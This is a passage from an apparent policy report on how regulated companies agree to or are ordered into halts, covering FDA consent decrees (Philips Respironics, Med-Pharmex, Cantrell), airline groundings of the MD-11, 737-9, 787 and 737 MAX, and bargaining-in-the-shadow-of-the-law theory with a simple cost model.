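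Unless the FDA set a different deadline, the company had ten business days to say whether it would comply or why it disagreed. The FDA would then confirm, change or withdraw the order. If the agency confirmed it, the company had to obey immediately and could challenge it in court only while obeying it. The FDA could skip this exchange by stating that the matter raised significant public health concerns. The company then had to stop as soon as it received the letter.

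Before a firm signs a consent decree, it can keep operating while the FDA tries to persuade the Justice Department and then a judge to stop it. After signing, the firm has to stay closed while it tries to persuade the judge to overturn the FDA's decision. The judge may do so only if the decision was "arbitrary and capricious," which roughly means that the agency had no reasonable basis for it. The judge looks only at the documents the FDA had when it decided, and neither side can demand further evidence from the other.

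A mistaken shutdown could therefore do serious damage before a court corrected it. The firm has accepted that risk in advance, often without knowing what the FDA might later object to. The best defense of the clause is that these firms have usually had several chances to correct their problems, and that the FDA uses the power sparingly, according to Weinman and colleagues. But the text of the decree requires very little restraint from the agency, so a firm has to trust the FDA to use the power carefully.

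### Liquidated damages

Liquidated damages are a sum that the parties fix in advance, so that nobody has to prove how much harm a breach caused. Weinman and colleagues describe the usual formula, which has three parts: an amount for each day the breach continues, the same amount for each violation on each day, and the retail value of the unlawful goods or a multiple of it. If *X* is the daily amount, *d* the number of days, *v* the number of violations and *R* the sum based on retail value, the total is:

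*Xd* + *Xvd* + *R*

Suppose the rate is $15,000 per day and per violation, and a firm commits three violations a day for 30 days. The firm owes $450,000 for the days and $1.35 million for the violations, a total of $1.8 million before adding the value of the goods.

Small differences in wording can greatly change the amount owed. The Downing Labs decree set charges of $10,000 a day and $10,000 "for each violation," but did not specify that the second charge recurs daily. If each of the three violations counts only once, the formula becomes *Xd* + *Xv* + *R*, and a firm paying the $15,000 rate would owe $495,000 plus the value of the goods, just over a quarter of the earlier figure.

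Caps matter even more. Weinman and colleagues cite two from 2019: $20 million a year for PharMEDium, a drug compounder, and $1 million in total for Aegerion, a pharmaceutical company. At $60,000 a day, the firm in the example would reach Aegerion's cap on the seventeenth day and PharMEDium's after eleven months. Once it reached the cap, it would owe nothing more under this clause for continuing the breach, and the government would have to rely on its other remedies.

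The California court's decree against Med-Pharmex set charges of $5,000 per day and $5,000 per violation, plus five times the retail value of each unlawful shipment, but capped the total at $250,000 a year. Three violations over 30 days would cost $165,000 if each violation counted once, and a single shipment with a retail value of $17,000 would use up the rest of the cap. A company with large sales might regard $250,000 a year as an acceptable cost. Without a cap, the charge based on retail value is often the better deterrent, because it grows with the sales that tempt a company to breach the decree.

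### Executives, buyers and the end of the decree

The FDA tries to name the executives who have the authority to correct the violations, because a fine on a company may not worry the person who decides whether to reopen a production line. Each named executive becomes personally subject to the court's order. The FDA's manual gives several reasons for naming executives: those at other companies will take more care, those named will take an active interest, and nobody can escape the injunction by renaming the company. In a 2023 case, for example, the government named the chief executive and head of quality at LGM Pharma, a Florida supplier of drug ingredients, according to the Department of Justice's *District Court Enters Permanent Injunction Against Florida-Based Drug Importer and Distributor*. The complaint alleged that inspectors found problems in 2022 similar to those they had found in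 2018.

After a firm closes, FDA staff should still check on it after six months and again after a year, and find out whether any named individual has gone into similar work.

A company also cannot easily escape a decree by selling its business. Decrees typically cover successors. Downing Labs, for example, had to give the FDA at least 15 days' notice of a sale and show the decree to any buyer. When Ben Venue Laboratories sold its drug factories after a 2013 decree, the buyer, Xellia Pharmaceuticals, took on the obligations, and the court changed the decree to reflect this.

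The FDA does not ordinarily ask a court to dissolve a decree, but it may agree not to oppose a firm that does. The firm must normally have complied continuously for a set period, "virtually always five years" according to the manual. Under the Downing Labs decree, that period began only after the company had met all its obligations, so the halt could end years before the decree did.

### Contempt and changes to the decree

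If a firm breaks its decree, the FDA must again work through the Justice Department, which asks the judge to make the firm explain why it should not be held in contempt. Civil contempt is meant to force compliance, so the judge can fine the firm for each day of the breach or jail a named executive until the firm obeys. Criminal contempt punishes a past breach, so the penalty stands even if the firm has since complied. Under the Downing Labs decree, the company would also pay the government's legal costs if the government won.

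Holding a firm in contempt takes longer than sending a shutdown letter because a judge has to act. But the letter has force because a firm that ignored it would be defying the court as well as the agency, and could be held in contempt.

A firm may want different terms if circumstances change after it signs a decree. The leading case is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), about a decree that required a new jail in Boston to hold detainees in single cells. The number of detainees grew, and the sheriff asked to put two in some cells. The Supreme Court held that a party seeking to modify a decree must show a significant change in the facts or the law, and that its proposal must be suitably tailored to that change. A court should not ordinarily modify a decree because of events the party anticipated when it signed.

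Many lower courts have since applied this test to decrees that don't involve public institutions. A drug company could use it if a new law made a term of its decree unlawful. The company would struggle if its only complaint was that the repairs cost about as much as it had expected, or that a competitor had taken its customers while it was closed, because both are foreseeable results of agreeing to a halt. Minor changes are much easier if both sides want them. Med-Pharmex and the FDA, for example, could extend any deadline in writing without asking the judge.

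### Philips Respironics

The largest recent device case began in June 2021, when Philips Respironics recalled sleep apnea machines and ventilators because the foam that muffled their noise could break down, and users could then inhale or swallow particles or chemicals. The recall affected 15 million devices worldwide, according to the FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics*. The company also stopped selling new sleep therapy machines in the United States that year. Philips (2024) described this as a voluntary decision to prioritize replacing and repairing the recalled devices.

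According to Philips, the Justice Department began talks in July 2022, the two sides announced the main terms in January 2024, and they completed the decree that April. The parties took eighteen months to agree on the main terms, and the court order came almost three years after the recall.

The decree therefore took away Philips's freedom to end a halt in American sales that was already in its third year. According to the Department of Justice's *Court Enjoins Philips Respironics*, the company could not resume until an outside expert had inspected its facilities, it had completed a plan for repairing, replacing or refunding the recalled devices, and the FDA had given written notice that it appeared to be in compliance. The second condition went beyond making future machines safe. It helped existing customers, who were not parties to the settlement, by requiring Philips to finish compensating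 them before it could return to the market.

The decree allowed Philips to keep servicing machines already in use, selling masks and replacement parts, and making certain devices that the FDA considered medically necessary. Philips could also export, but to export a model it was using as a replacement, it generally had to have supplied the registered American patients waiting for that model, be on schedule with the recall plan, and hold enough stock to meet a year of American demand. The FDA believed that other manufacturers could meet demand for sleep therapy machines, which made it easier to keep Philips's new ones off the market.

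The decree named Roy Jakobs, the parent company's chief executive. It also required an independent expert to review Philips's tests of the new silicone foam, which was already in many replacement machines. ProPublica's *After Recall, Philips Must Launch New Safeguards in DOJ Agreement* reported that the company would face regular inspections for five years and pay part of its revenue to the government.

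That payment shows how a settlement can go further than the text of a statute. The food and drug law does not explicitly let the government collect a firm's profits from unlawful sales. Weinman and colleagues found that courts had nevertheless upheld such claims, or similar ones for repaying customers, in all three notable cases in which defendants contested them. They also noted that the power remained controversial and that the government had rarely used it in recent years. Because Philips consented, the government did not have to defend that power again.

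### Med-Pharmex and Cantrell

The sequence at Med-Pharmex was similar on a smaller scale. The company told the court that it had stopped making sterile drugs around July 2020 and did not intend to resume. The decree came sixteen months later and barred the company from resuming without an expert's review and the FDA's written permission. It could still make non-sterile drugs, subject to audits, and the FDA agreed not to withhold approval of new ones solely because of the plant's existing inspection rating.

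Such a decree is useful even when the company has already stopped, because the company's intentions or owners may change. If Med-Pharmex had only promised not to resume, new management could have decided otherwise. Under the decree, resuming would have been contempt of court.

The halt at Cantrell Drug Company, a drug compounder, is harder to describe as a pause. Its 2018 decree barred it from compounding until it had corrected its problems and shown that it met manufacturing standards. The FDA cleared it to resume only five months after the court entered the decree, but by then it had declared bankruptcy, and it closed soon afterwards, according to Weinman and colleagues.

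The decree worked on its own terms, since Cantrell made the corrections and the FDA let it reopen. Cantrell may have had other financial troubles, so the decree was not necessarily the only cause of its failure. Still, a halt that covers a firm's entire business uses up its cash while its customers find other suppliers. Philips could keep its group financial forecast unchanged because Respironics was one of its many businesses, and even Respironics kept selling parts and exporting. A small firm that expects to end up like Cantrell has much more reason to resist signing, however reasonable the release conditions are.

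### Recent decrees and the Justice Department's reorganization

The government still obtains consent decrees, though few recent ones concern drugs. In March 2025 a Maryland court entered one against Totally Cool, an ice cream manufacturer where FDA inspectors had found *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause serious illness. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026), the inspections had prompted the FDA to suspend the facility's registration and the company to recall more than 60 products in June 2024. An agency that can order a halt by itself, as the FDA did here about nine months before the decree, does not have to leave a plant running while lawyers negotiate.

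In April 2025 AniCell Biotech, an Arizona company, agreed to a consent decree after it continued to sell unapproved animal treatments made from horse amniotic tissue despite several FDA warnings. According to Ryan and Schwendeman's *2025 Significant Settlements*, the company had to destroy its unapproved products and, with a few exceptions, stop operating until it complied with the decree. Ropes & Gray called the case one of the year's only drug-related injunctions under the food and drug law.

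On September 30, 2025, the Justice Department disbanded its Consumer Protection Branch, which had handled both civil and criminal cases and had represented the government against LGM Pharma. Civil cases, including consent decrees, went to a new Enforcement Section in the Civil Division, and criminal cases went to a Health and Safety Unit in the Criminal Division's Fraud Section.

Ropes & Gray expected the loss of a single specialist office to affect the speed and consistency of enforcement, and thought more of the work might fall to local U.S. Attorneys' Offices with less experience. Both the FDA and the Justice Department had also lost many experienced staff. But a May 2025 executive order discouraged criminal prosecution of regulatory offenses that require no proof of intent, which could lead the government to seek more injunctions instead.

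The new arrangement can still produce consent decrees. On September 21, 2026, a federal court ordered Gold Star Distribution, a warehouse operator, to stop distributing food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics until it fixed its operations, according to the FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Gold Star Distribution, Inc* (2026). The reorganization may have a larger effect on negotiations that never reach a court, where it would be harder to see. Firms accept the FDA's terms largely because they expect the Justice Department to sue and win if they refuse. If they come to doubt that the department has the staff to sue promptly, they can hold out for weaker terms or keep operating while they negotiate.

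## Airlines' voluntary groundings

An airline can stop flying an aircraft type without a court order, a settlement or even a letter from its regulator. Such voluntary groundings often involve no agreement with a regulator, so the airline sets its own condition for resuming flights and may resume them when it likes.

The airline's freedom is limited by its duty never to fly an aircraft that isn't airworthy. But in the first days after an unexplained accident, nobody knows whether the other aircraft of that type are airworthy, so this duty rarely settles whether to keep flying them.

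Everyday language hides the difference between a voluntary and an ordered grounding, as it did at San Onofre. BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) says the regulator grounded the MD-11 after a fatal crash. That is true, but the two largest operators had stopped flying it the day before.

### Airline, manufacturer and regulator

An airline controls its own schedule, so it can ground aircraft fastest. It can also act on a suspicion, whereas the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive only if it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. In an emergency, the FAA can send a directive straight to the owners, who must obey it as soon as they receive it.

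The manufacturer has no authority over an airline that has bought its aircraft, and the airline breaks no rule by ignoring its advice to stop flying them. But airlines have good reasons to listen. The manufacturer holds the design data, hears about faults from operators around the world and usually has engineers assisting the accident investigators, so it may know something that a single airline can't. It also has little to gain from raising a false alarm about its own product. The airline will probably need the manufacturer's help to work out what to inspect and how to repair the aircraft so that it can return to service. An airline that kept flying and had a second crash would also have to explain in court why it had ignored the warning.

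Relying on the manufacturer is risky because it may judge its own product too kindly. In May 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, disclosed that Boeing had asked the FAA in 2014 to lengthen the interval before a detailed inspection of the MD-11's engine mounts from 19,900 flights to 29,200. By then, Boeing had received five reports of a bearing in those mounts breaking much earlier. The aircraft that crashed in November 2025 had made 21,043 flights. Under the old interval, its inspection would have been due about 1,100 flights before the crash, though inspectors might not have found the damage.

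### The MD-11 after the Louisville crash

On November 4, 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo jet broke off during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, along with most of the pylon that attached it to the wing. The jet crashed just beyond the airport. Fifteen people died, including the three pilots and a man who died of his injuries on Christmas Day.

UPS kept flying MD-11s at first. FreightWaves' *UPS and FedEx halt MD-11 flying to conduct safety review* reports that on Thursday, two days after the crash, another UPS MD-11 flew from Louisville to Honolulu, the same route as the plane that crashed. Late on Friday, November 7, Boeing, which had inherited the MD-11 when it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, said it had advised all three operators to suspend flights while it did more engineering analysis. UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11 fleets that night, and both cited the recommendation.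 UPS said it had acted "proactively at the recommendation of the aircraft manufacturer", which presents the grounding as both its own initiative and a response to Boeing's advice.

The MD-11 mattered much more to some carriers than to others. The day after the crash, FedEx had 27 in service, UPS had 26 and Western Global Airlines, a small cargo carrier in Florida, had four, according to a count by the aviation data firm Cirium published in Air Cargo News. Another 51 were in storage. The type made up about 9 percent of UPS's fleet and 4 percent of FedEx's. Both companies had other aircraft to fall back on, but they were giving up capacity just before the holiday peak. Patrick Penfield, a supply-chain professor at Syracuse University, estimated that shoppers could see delays of a day or two in mid-December (Anderson, 2025, *Order holiday gifts early, as flight cuts and grounding of MD-11 planes*).

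On Saturday, November 8, the FAA issued emergency directive 2025-23-51, which barred MD-11s from flying until their operators had inspected them and made any necessary repairs using an FAA-approved method. The FAA skipped the usual public comment period because of the danger. The halt at UPS and FedEx had been purely voluntary for about a day before the directive.

A second directive followed on November 14. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) explains that the agency extended the ban to the older DC-10 and MD-10 because their pylons are similar in design to the MD-11's. The agency estimated that the wider ban affected 167 US-registered aircraft. This was far more than the 57 active MD-11s that Cirium counted, partly because a directive also covers aircraft in storage.

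### What Western Global did

Western Global had received the same advice from Boeing as UPS and FedEx, but it was still flying the morning after Boeing's announcement. Airways (2025), an aviation magazine, reported on November 8 that one of Western Global's MD-11s had left Anchorage for Miami that morning as flight KD618, and that the company had announced no grounding. Airportia's *KD 618 Anchorage to Miami Flight Status* records a departure at 4:23 a.m. and a landing at 3:24 p.m., which fits a seven-hour flight if both times are local.

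Airportia's log names the wrong carrier for the flight and doesn't give the aircraft type, so we depend on Airways for the claim that the plane was an MD-11. That claim is consistent with the tracking data in Flightradar24's *Boeing recommends MD-11 operators suspend flights*, which lists four Western Global MD-11s that had flown in the week before the recommendation. Airportia's log also shows the same flight number on November 3 and 5, which suggests a routine flight rather than a special trip to bring an aircraft home.

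The plane probably took off before the FAA's order, which would make the flight legal. The flight is also weak evidence of defiance, because Western Global may have needed another day to decide. The company did not answer a reporter's question that Saturday, and the FAA's order came so soon that nobody can tell whether it would have followed Boeing's advice on its own. Unlike the other two operators, it did not stop on the night of the recommendation.

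Stopping would certainly have cost Western Global much more. It had an estimated four to six working MD-11s, and its only other aircraft were about three Boeing 747s, so MD-11s made up more than half of its active fleet. On November 21 it told all its MD-11 pilots that it was furloughing them indefinitely from the next day. A former employee put the number at about 75, roughly half of the company's pilots. In its letter to staff, quoted at length in FreightWaves' *MD-11 freighters face ‘extended grounding’ for inspections, airline says*, the company warned that the situation threatened its survival. Western Global had come through bankruptcy only two years earlier.

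### How the MD-11 returned

At first the companies expected a short halt. According to Western Global's letter, Boeing had hoped to have approval by November 14 for an inspection method that would not require taking the structure apart. FedEx's chief financial officer suggested on November 11 that the inspections would be fairly quick. Then investigators reported fatigue cracks (cracks that grow under repeated stress) in the part that had attached the engine to the wing, and Boeing told the operators they would need much more invasive inspections, along with repairs and new parts.

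The FAA approved Boeing's procedure for returning the MD-11 to service in May 2026, six months after the crash. Kulisch reported in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that FedEx had worked with Boeing on a replacement for the faulty pylon bearing, and that every aircraft needed the new part before it could fly. FedEx planned to remove the pylons wherever the planes were parked and ship them to Memphis and Indianapolis for the work. It resumed commercial MD-11 service with two flights on May 10.

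The halt ended differently for the three operators. UPS never resumed. It had been phasing out its MD-11s since 2023, and in January 2026 it announced that it had retired the rest, at a cost of $137 million. By then its grounding was no longer a halt in the sense used here, because UPS had ruled out resuming. FedEx had four MD-11s flying by June and had retired five others, according to the aviation reporter Vasile, in *FedEx*. BNN Bloomberg reported on December 1 that FedEx had 29 MD-11s, planned to retire them by 2032, and had returned most of them to service by the end of September. One of them had overrun a runway in Miami about a week before that report, and the NTSB was investigating. Western Global also resumed in May, but with only one aircraft. Its other thirteen MD-11s were still inactive, according to ch-aviation, an airline data service.

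### Alaska Airlines and the 737-9

The FAA took over within a day in the MD-11 case, so that case doesn't show what airlines do when they control their own return to service. Alaska Airlines' actions in January 2024 partly show this.

On the evening of January 5, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Boeing 737-9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely. Alaska grounded all 65 of its 737-9s that night and said it expected to finish inspecting them within days. By the next morning it had returned 18 of them to service, on the grounds that mechanics had already checked their panels during recent heavy maintenance.

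The FAA issued its own order later that day, less than 24 hours after the accident, grounding about 171 aircraft worldwide. Alaska pulled the 18 planes from service again while it found out whether its earlier checks satisfied the FAA. United Airlines, which had 79 of the aircraft, had not grounded them before the order.

Alaska grounded its planes faster than anyone could have forced it to, but it also decided what counted as a sufficient inspection before investigators knew why the panel came off. The FAA did not approve an inspection method until January 24, and in the meantime both Alaska and United found loose hardware on some of their parked aircraft. Alaska may have been right about the 18 planes, but it could not have known that on January 6, and under a purely voluntary grounding its own opinion would have been enough to clear them.

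### Japan's airlines and the 787

A recommendation from Boeing directly prompted the MD-11 groundings, but airlines sometimes ground planes without one. On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in an empty Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. The airline kept flying its other 787s. Four days later, American officials announced a review of the aircraft but said they considered it safe. On the morning of January 16, Japan time, pilots of an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing at Takamatsu after a battery warning and a smell of smoke.

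Within hours of the emergency landing, All Nippon had grounded its 17 Boeing 787s and Japan Airlines its seven, together nearly half of the 50 delivered worldwide. Boeing had not advised the airlines to stop flying them. United, the only American airline with the type, kept its six aircraft in service until the FAA's order, about a day after the landing.

The FAA's directives apply to aircraft on the American register, so its order did not directly bind the Japanese airlines. Japan's transport ministry then issued its own order, as did regulators elsewhere. The two airlines had grounded their 787s voluntarily, but they now needed regulators' permission to resume flights. The 787 stayed out of service for more than three months while Boeing redesigned the battery system.

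### American airlines and the 737 MAX

American airlines kept flying the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 until the government ordered them to stop. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on Sunday, March 10, killing all 157 people on board, less than five months after another MAX had crashed in Indonesia. Ethiopian Airlines and Cayman Airways stopped flying the MAX within about a day, and China's regulator ordered its airlines to do the same on Monday. The American order came on Wednesday.

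Several other foreign airlines had stopped flying the MAX by then. Fortune (2019) reported that the Russian airline S7 grounded its two MAXs from just after midnight on Wednesday, Moscow time, until it received detailed information about the crash. Sunwing, a Canadian airline, suspended its four "for evolving commercial reasons unrelated to safety". If that was true, Sunwing's decision was not a halt as defined here. Companies don't always give their real reasons for stopping, which makes voluntary halts hard to count.

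The American airlines could have stopped flying the aircraft at fairly low cost. Southwest had 34 of them, more than any other American carrier, but used them for less than 5 percent of its 4,000 daily flights, according to Fortune (2019). American Airlines had 24 and used them for 85 of its 6,700 daily flights. UPS later grounded a larger share of its fleet just before its busiest season.

The airlines, however, had different information. Boeing maintained that the MAX was safe until the day of the FAA's order, March 13, when it recommended a worldwide suspension. On March 12, the FAA had said publicly that it saw no basis for a grounding. An airline that grounded its MAXs at that point would have contradicted both the manufacturer and the regulator, and told its passengers that the aircraft they had flown on the day before might not be safe. A regulator that vouches for an aircraft therefore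 makes a voluntary grounding less likely, even if it does not intend to.

Among the American airlines in these four cases, UPS and Alaska stopped before the FAA's order, and each had just had an accident. Most of those that had not had one kept flying until the order, as United did in 2013 and 2024 and Southwest and American did in 2019. FedEx was the exception. It stopped at the same time as UPS, after UPS's crash, probably because Boeing had advised it to. The pattern does not hold abroad, where Cayman Airways stopped flying the MAX within about a day of another airline's crash. Four well-known cases can't establish a rule, and Western Global had the same advice as FedEx, but the cases suggest that a manufacturer's recommendation can help to persuade an airline that has not had an accident itself.

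### What the order adds

In three of the four cases, airlines flying in the United States or Japan grounded their aircraft before the FAA ordered it. Counting airlines everywhere, this happened in all four. The orders still mattered. Kulisch, in *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection*, wrote that the directive of November 8 "formalizes the voluntary decision" by UPS and FedEx. That is a fair description of that Saturday, when the order grounded no additional aircraft at either company, but it doesn't describe the following six months well.

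Unlike a voluntary grounding, an order binds operators that would rather keep flying. The FAA's order made the halt compulsory for Western Global, as earlier orders had for United, Southwest and American. An order can also cover owners whom nobody has asked to stop. Boeing addressed its recommendation to the three airlines that flew the MD-11, and the ban covered DC-10s and MD-10s only because the FAA looked at the design of their pylons.

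UPS and FedEx had stopped flying their MD-11s for a safety review of no stated length, and each could set its own standard for resuming. The FAA's directive let an MD-11 fly again only after inspection and repair by a method that the manager of a named FAA office had approved, and on November 8 no such method existed. It also barred special permits, which can let an owner fly a grounded aircraft to a repair base, unless the same office approved them.

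Boeing designed the return procedure, and the directive let a unit of Boeing staff approve alternative repairs under authority delegated by the FAA. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineering but made the decision to accept it.

It is hard to say how long the airlines would have waited without an order. Boeing concluded that a simple inspection would not be enough, and an airline that resumed flights against that advice would have taken an enormous risk. UPS went further than the FAA required and retired its fleet. But Alaska began returning aircraft to service overnight, and Western Global was losing the income from most of its fleet and was unsure it would survive. The case for a binding release condition is strongest for a company in that position, because the pressure to accept a quick inspection grows with every week its aircraft are grounded.

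An order also gives outsiders a way to try to influence the halt. The FAA invited comments on the November 14 directive until January 8, 2026, though the directive was already in force. In April, McGarvey (2026), the member of Congress for Louisville, urged the agency to ground the MD-11 permanently, citing at least ten accidents since 1990 that had each destroyed one of the aircraft. The FAA cleared the MD-11 to return about two weeks later. Although McGarvey's request failed, he could make it to an agency with the power to grant it. Had the halt remained voluntary, he would have had to persuade each airline separately.

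Finally, an order reduces the business an airline loses by stopping alone. An airline that grounds its aircraft while a competitor keeps flying the same type may lose customers to the company that took the greater risk. After November 8, no American airline could gain business by continuing to fly the MD-11. But the order could not protect operators from losing work to airlines with other aircraft. UPS hired Cargojet and Amerijet to carry some of its freight in Boeing 757s and 767s.

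## Why companies agree to stop

Companies that agree to stop often lose little by agreeing, because a regulator could have forced them to stop anyway. UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11s a day before the FAA ordered it, and the NRC could have ordered Edison to keep San Onofre shut. Legal scholars call negotiating under this kind of threat "bargaining in the shadow of the law."

### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

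Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) tried to explain in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* why so few divorcing couples, probably under 10 percent, fight in court. They argued that the result a court would impose gives each spouse "bargaining chips," because neither will accept less than a trial would bring.

In their example, a couple must divide $10,000 of stock, and a trial would cost each of them $1,000. If a court were certain to split the stock equally, each would have $4,000 after a trial, so both do better by settling for $5,000 each. A husband who threatens to sue unless he gets $5,500 is probably bluffing, since suing would leave him with $4,000.

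Some couples still go to court. One spouse may overestimate the chance of winning, a bluff may go too far, or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide. A halt can be divided, even though a reactor is either on or off. Edison proposed running at 70 percent power, and a company and its regulator can also bargain over how long the halt lasts, what it covers and what will end it.

The law influences a negotiation only if the negotiators have some idea of what a court would do. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, based on interviews with a small sample of divorced men and women, treats the law's influence as an open question that may depend on how involved lawyers were and where people got their information. Companies usually have lawyers who know the regulator's record, so the law probably affects their decisions more than it affects most divorces.

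### A simple model

The same reasoning gives a simple model of a company's decision. Let *A* be the cost of an agreed halt, *O* the cost of an ordered one, and *p* the chance that refusing will bring an order. Let *R* be the other costs of refusing, such as damage to the company's reputation and greater liability if something goes wrong. The company agrees if:

*A* ≤ *pO* + *R*

An ordered halt usually costs a company more than an agreed one because the company has less say over the terms and gets worse publicity. A hypothetical company might lose $30 million in an agreed halt and $80 million in an ordered one.

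| Chance of an order (*p*) | Expected cost of an order (*pO*) | Other costs (*R*) needed for the company to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $40 million | None |
| 0.2 | $16 million | At least $14 million |
| 0 | $0 | At least $30 million |

If refusing has no other costs, the company agrees only when the chance of an order is at least 37.5 percent. When the chance is lower, the risk of liability can still make agreeing worthwhile. At a 20 percent chance of an order, for example, refusing is $14 million cheaper than agreeing, and a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the company $1.4 billion closes that gap. If nobody can order a halt, the accident would have to cost $3 billion at the same 1 percent risk.

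A regulator can win agreement by making an order more likely or by asking for less. At *p* = 0.2, a company that would lose nothing else by refusing would still accept a halt that cost it up to $16 million. A high rate of agreement may therefore mean that companies take the regulator's threats seriously, or that the regulator has settled for weak terms. An agreed halt also costs a company more if its competitors keep operating, which is a particular worry for AI developers.

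A company's attitude to risk also affects whether it agrees to stop. At *p* = 0.3, the expected cost of an order is $24 million, so a company that cares only about averages would refuse a $30 million halt, but one that could not survive an $80 million loss might accept it. Mnookin and Kornhauser found that uncertainty puts the more cautious side at a disadvantage because it will give up more to avoid a gamble.

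### The enforcement pyramid

If a regulator can only punish a company by closing it permanently, the company may reasonably doubt that the regulator will ever do so. *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, addresses this problem with a pyramid of enforcement measures. Regulators start with persuasion at the base and, if a company does not cooperate, move up through warnings and fines to suspending or revoking its license. If the company starts to cooperate, they move back down. Most cases should end near the base because companies know that tougher measures can follow.

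In the model, the intermediate steps keep *p* high because a regulator that can escalate gradually is more likely to carry out its threats. A company that has seen the regulator take one step also has reason to expect the next.

The NRC has most of the steps in an enforcement pyramid, from notices of deviation up to orders, and a company that refuses a confirmatory action letter can expect the next step. The FDA lacks a step near the top, because it can warn a drug manufacturer on its own but ordinarily needs a court to make the manufacturer stop.

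Escalation works best on companies that are weighing costs. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) lists it alongside other approaches, including one that responds to a company's reasons for breaking the rules. A company that has misunderstood a technical requirement needs an explanation more than the threat of a harsher penalty.

### What the model leaves out

The model holds *p* fixed, but *p* depends on what an order would cost the regulator. Suppose an agency can afford ten court cases a year and picks its targets at random. If 20 companies refuse to stop, each faces a 50 percent chance of an order, and the company in the example should agree to stop. If 50 refuse, the chance falls to 20 percent, and refusing is cheaper unless the other costs of refusing reach $14 million. With the same budget, the agency could therefore see most companies comply or most refuse, depending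 on what each company expects the others to do.

The FDA's threats to sue also depend on the Justice Department, which decides whether to bring the lawsuit. *Litigating Authority for the FDA* (2022) calls the FDA a "captive client" because the department also decides what to argue and whether to appeal. If there is a 70 percent chance that the FDA will ask for a lawsuit and a 70 percent chance that the Justice Department will then bring one, the probability of a lawsuit, *p*, is only about 0.5.

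The model also treats each halt as a single encounter, but a reactor operator or a large drug company will need its regulator's approval many times. Parrillo (2025), in *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, searched court records to find out how often companies sue health and safety regulators. Between 1989 and January 2024, no nuclear plant operator sued the NRC over health or safety. The FDA rejected 123 new drugs from 2008 to 2023, and none of the companies brought a serious court challenge, although developing a drug costs well over $1 billion on average.

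Fear accounts for some of this restraint. Thomas Perkins, a former chairman of the biotechnology company Genentech, said that if a company sued the FDA, the agency would "crucify you for ever after." A former general counsel of a large drug manufacturer told Parrillo that companies feared reprisals more than they needed to. Even an exaggerated fear adds to *R*, so it can persuade a company to agree when an order is unlikely.

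Frequent dealings with a regulator are not enough to prevent lawsuits, however. Coal mine operators and electricity generators also deal constantly with their regulators, yet they sue often. Parrillo argues that companies avoid open conflict when the regulator's mission also serves their commercial interests. Drug companies sell more because patients and doctors trust the FDA's approval, and nuclear companies need a public that fears accidents to trust the NRC. A company has less to gain commercially from rules that protect its workers or people who live downwind.

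These figures are only indirect evidence about halts. Parrillo counted lawsuits that companies brought against regulators, so the figures leave out any company that refused to stop and waited for the government to sue.

Companies that do not sue may resist in other ways. From 1980 until the late 1990s, the NRC rated nuclear plants and put the worst on a watch list. Being listed generally led to a shutdown, which the agency either ordered or pressed the company to accept. Over that period, more than three dozen reactors stayed shut for over a year. The industry considered the ratings arbitrary, and in a 1994 survey plant staff said they did not object to inspectors' findings for fear of retribution.

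No operator sued over the program, but the industry turned to Congress, and in 1998 senators made the NRC replace it by threatening budget cuts. In the first sixteen years of the new program, only two shutdowns lasted more than a year. David Lochbaum, a longtime critic of the industry at the Union of Concerned Scientists, considered the new program far better and suggested that it led plants to fix problems earlier, so the small number of long shutdowns need not mean that the NRC had become too lenient. Still, the episode shows that companies can comply with a regulator's demands for years while working to change its power to make those demands.

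Finally, managers may stop because they think continuing would be dangerous, whichever option looks better financially. Alaska Airlines grounded its 737-9s on the night of the accident, before the FAA had acted. But managers who wrongly believe their plant is safe will underestimate the cost of an accident, and so will see less reason to stop.

### What the regulator gains

An agreement saves the regulator most of the work of defending an order at a hearing or proving its case to a judge. The FDA, for example, encouraged the animal feed industry to take voluntary measures against the overuse of antibiotics because the agency believed that formally withdrawing its approvals would take too long (Heinzerling, 2013).

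A regulator can find agreements so convenient that it does not want the power to give orders. Noah (2008), in *The Little Agency That Could*, reports that the FDA generally resisted proposals to give it explicit authority to order recalls. Noah quotes a lawyer who said the agency feared that Congress would attach slow procedures to the new power. Companies already complied with most of the FDA's requests because they expected court action and bad publicity if they refused.

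Settling early saves both sides effort, but it also means nobody independent examines the evidence. A company may stop unnecessarily because the regulator is mistaken, or resume too soon because the regulator has accepted a weak promise.

### The arm-twisting debate

Noah had criticized such threats in a 1997 article, *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority*. An agency engages in arm-twisting when it threatens a penalty, or the loss of a benefit, to get "voluntary" compliance with a request. Often this is a quicker way to get a result that the law already allows, but Noah's main concern was that agencies also use it to get things they have no power to require.

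For example, in a 1991 consent decree, the drug company Syntex agreed to run corrective advertisements for its painkiller Naprosyn and to let the FDA review all its promotional material in advance for two years. The law generally bars the FDA from requiring advance review. The agency had reportedly threatened to seize the company's entire stock of Naprosyn if Syntex didn't agree.

Noah also objects that companies have little chance to challenge these demands in court. A company that does what an FDA warning letter asks can no longer contest the letter's legal basis. If it sues instead, the FDA argues that the lawsuit is premature because the agency has not yet taken final action. *Life in the Law's Shadow* (2016) proposes that the constitutional right to due process should apply as soon as an agency makes a threat, even one it might never carry out.

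Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, answers Noah directly, arguing that threats can be better than formal rules when an industry is changing rapidly and the facts are unclear, as they often are after a new technology or business model appears. He accepts that informal methods are much harder to justify in a settled industry. Brito (2014) replies that governing by threat undermines the rule of law, and disputes Wu's examples of successful threats.

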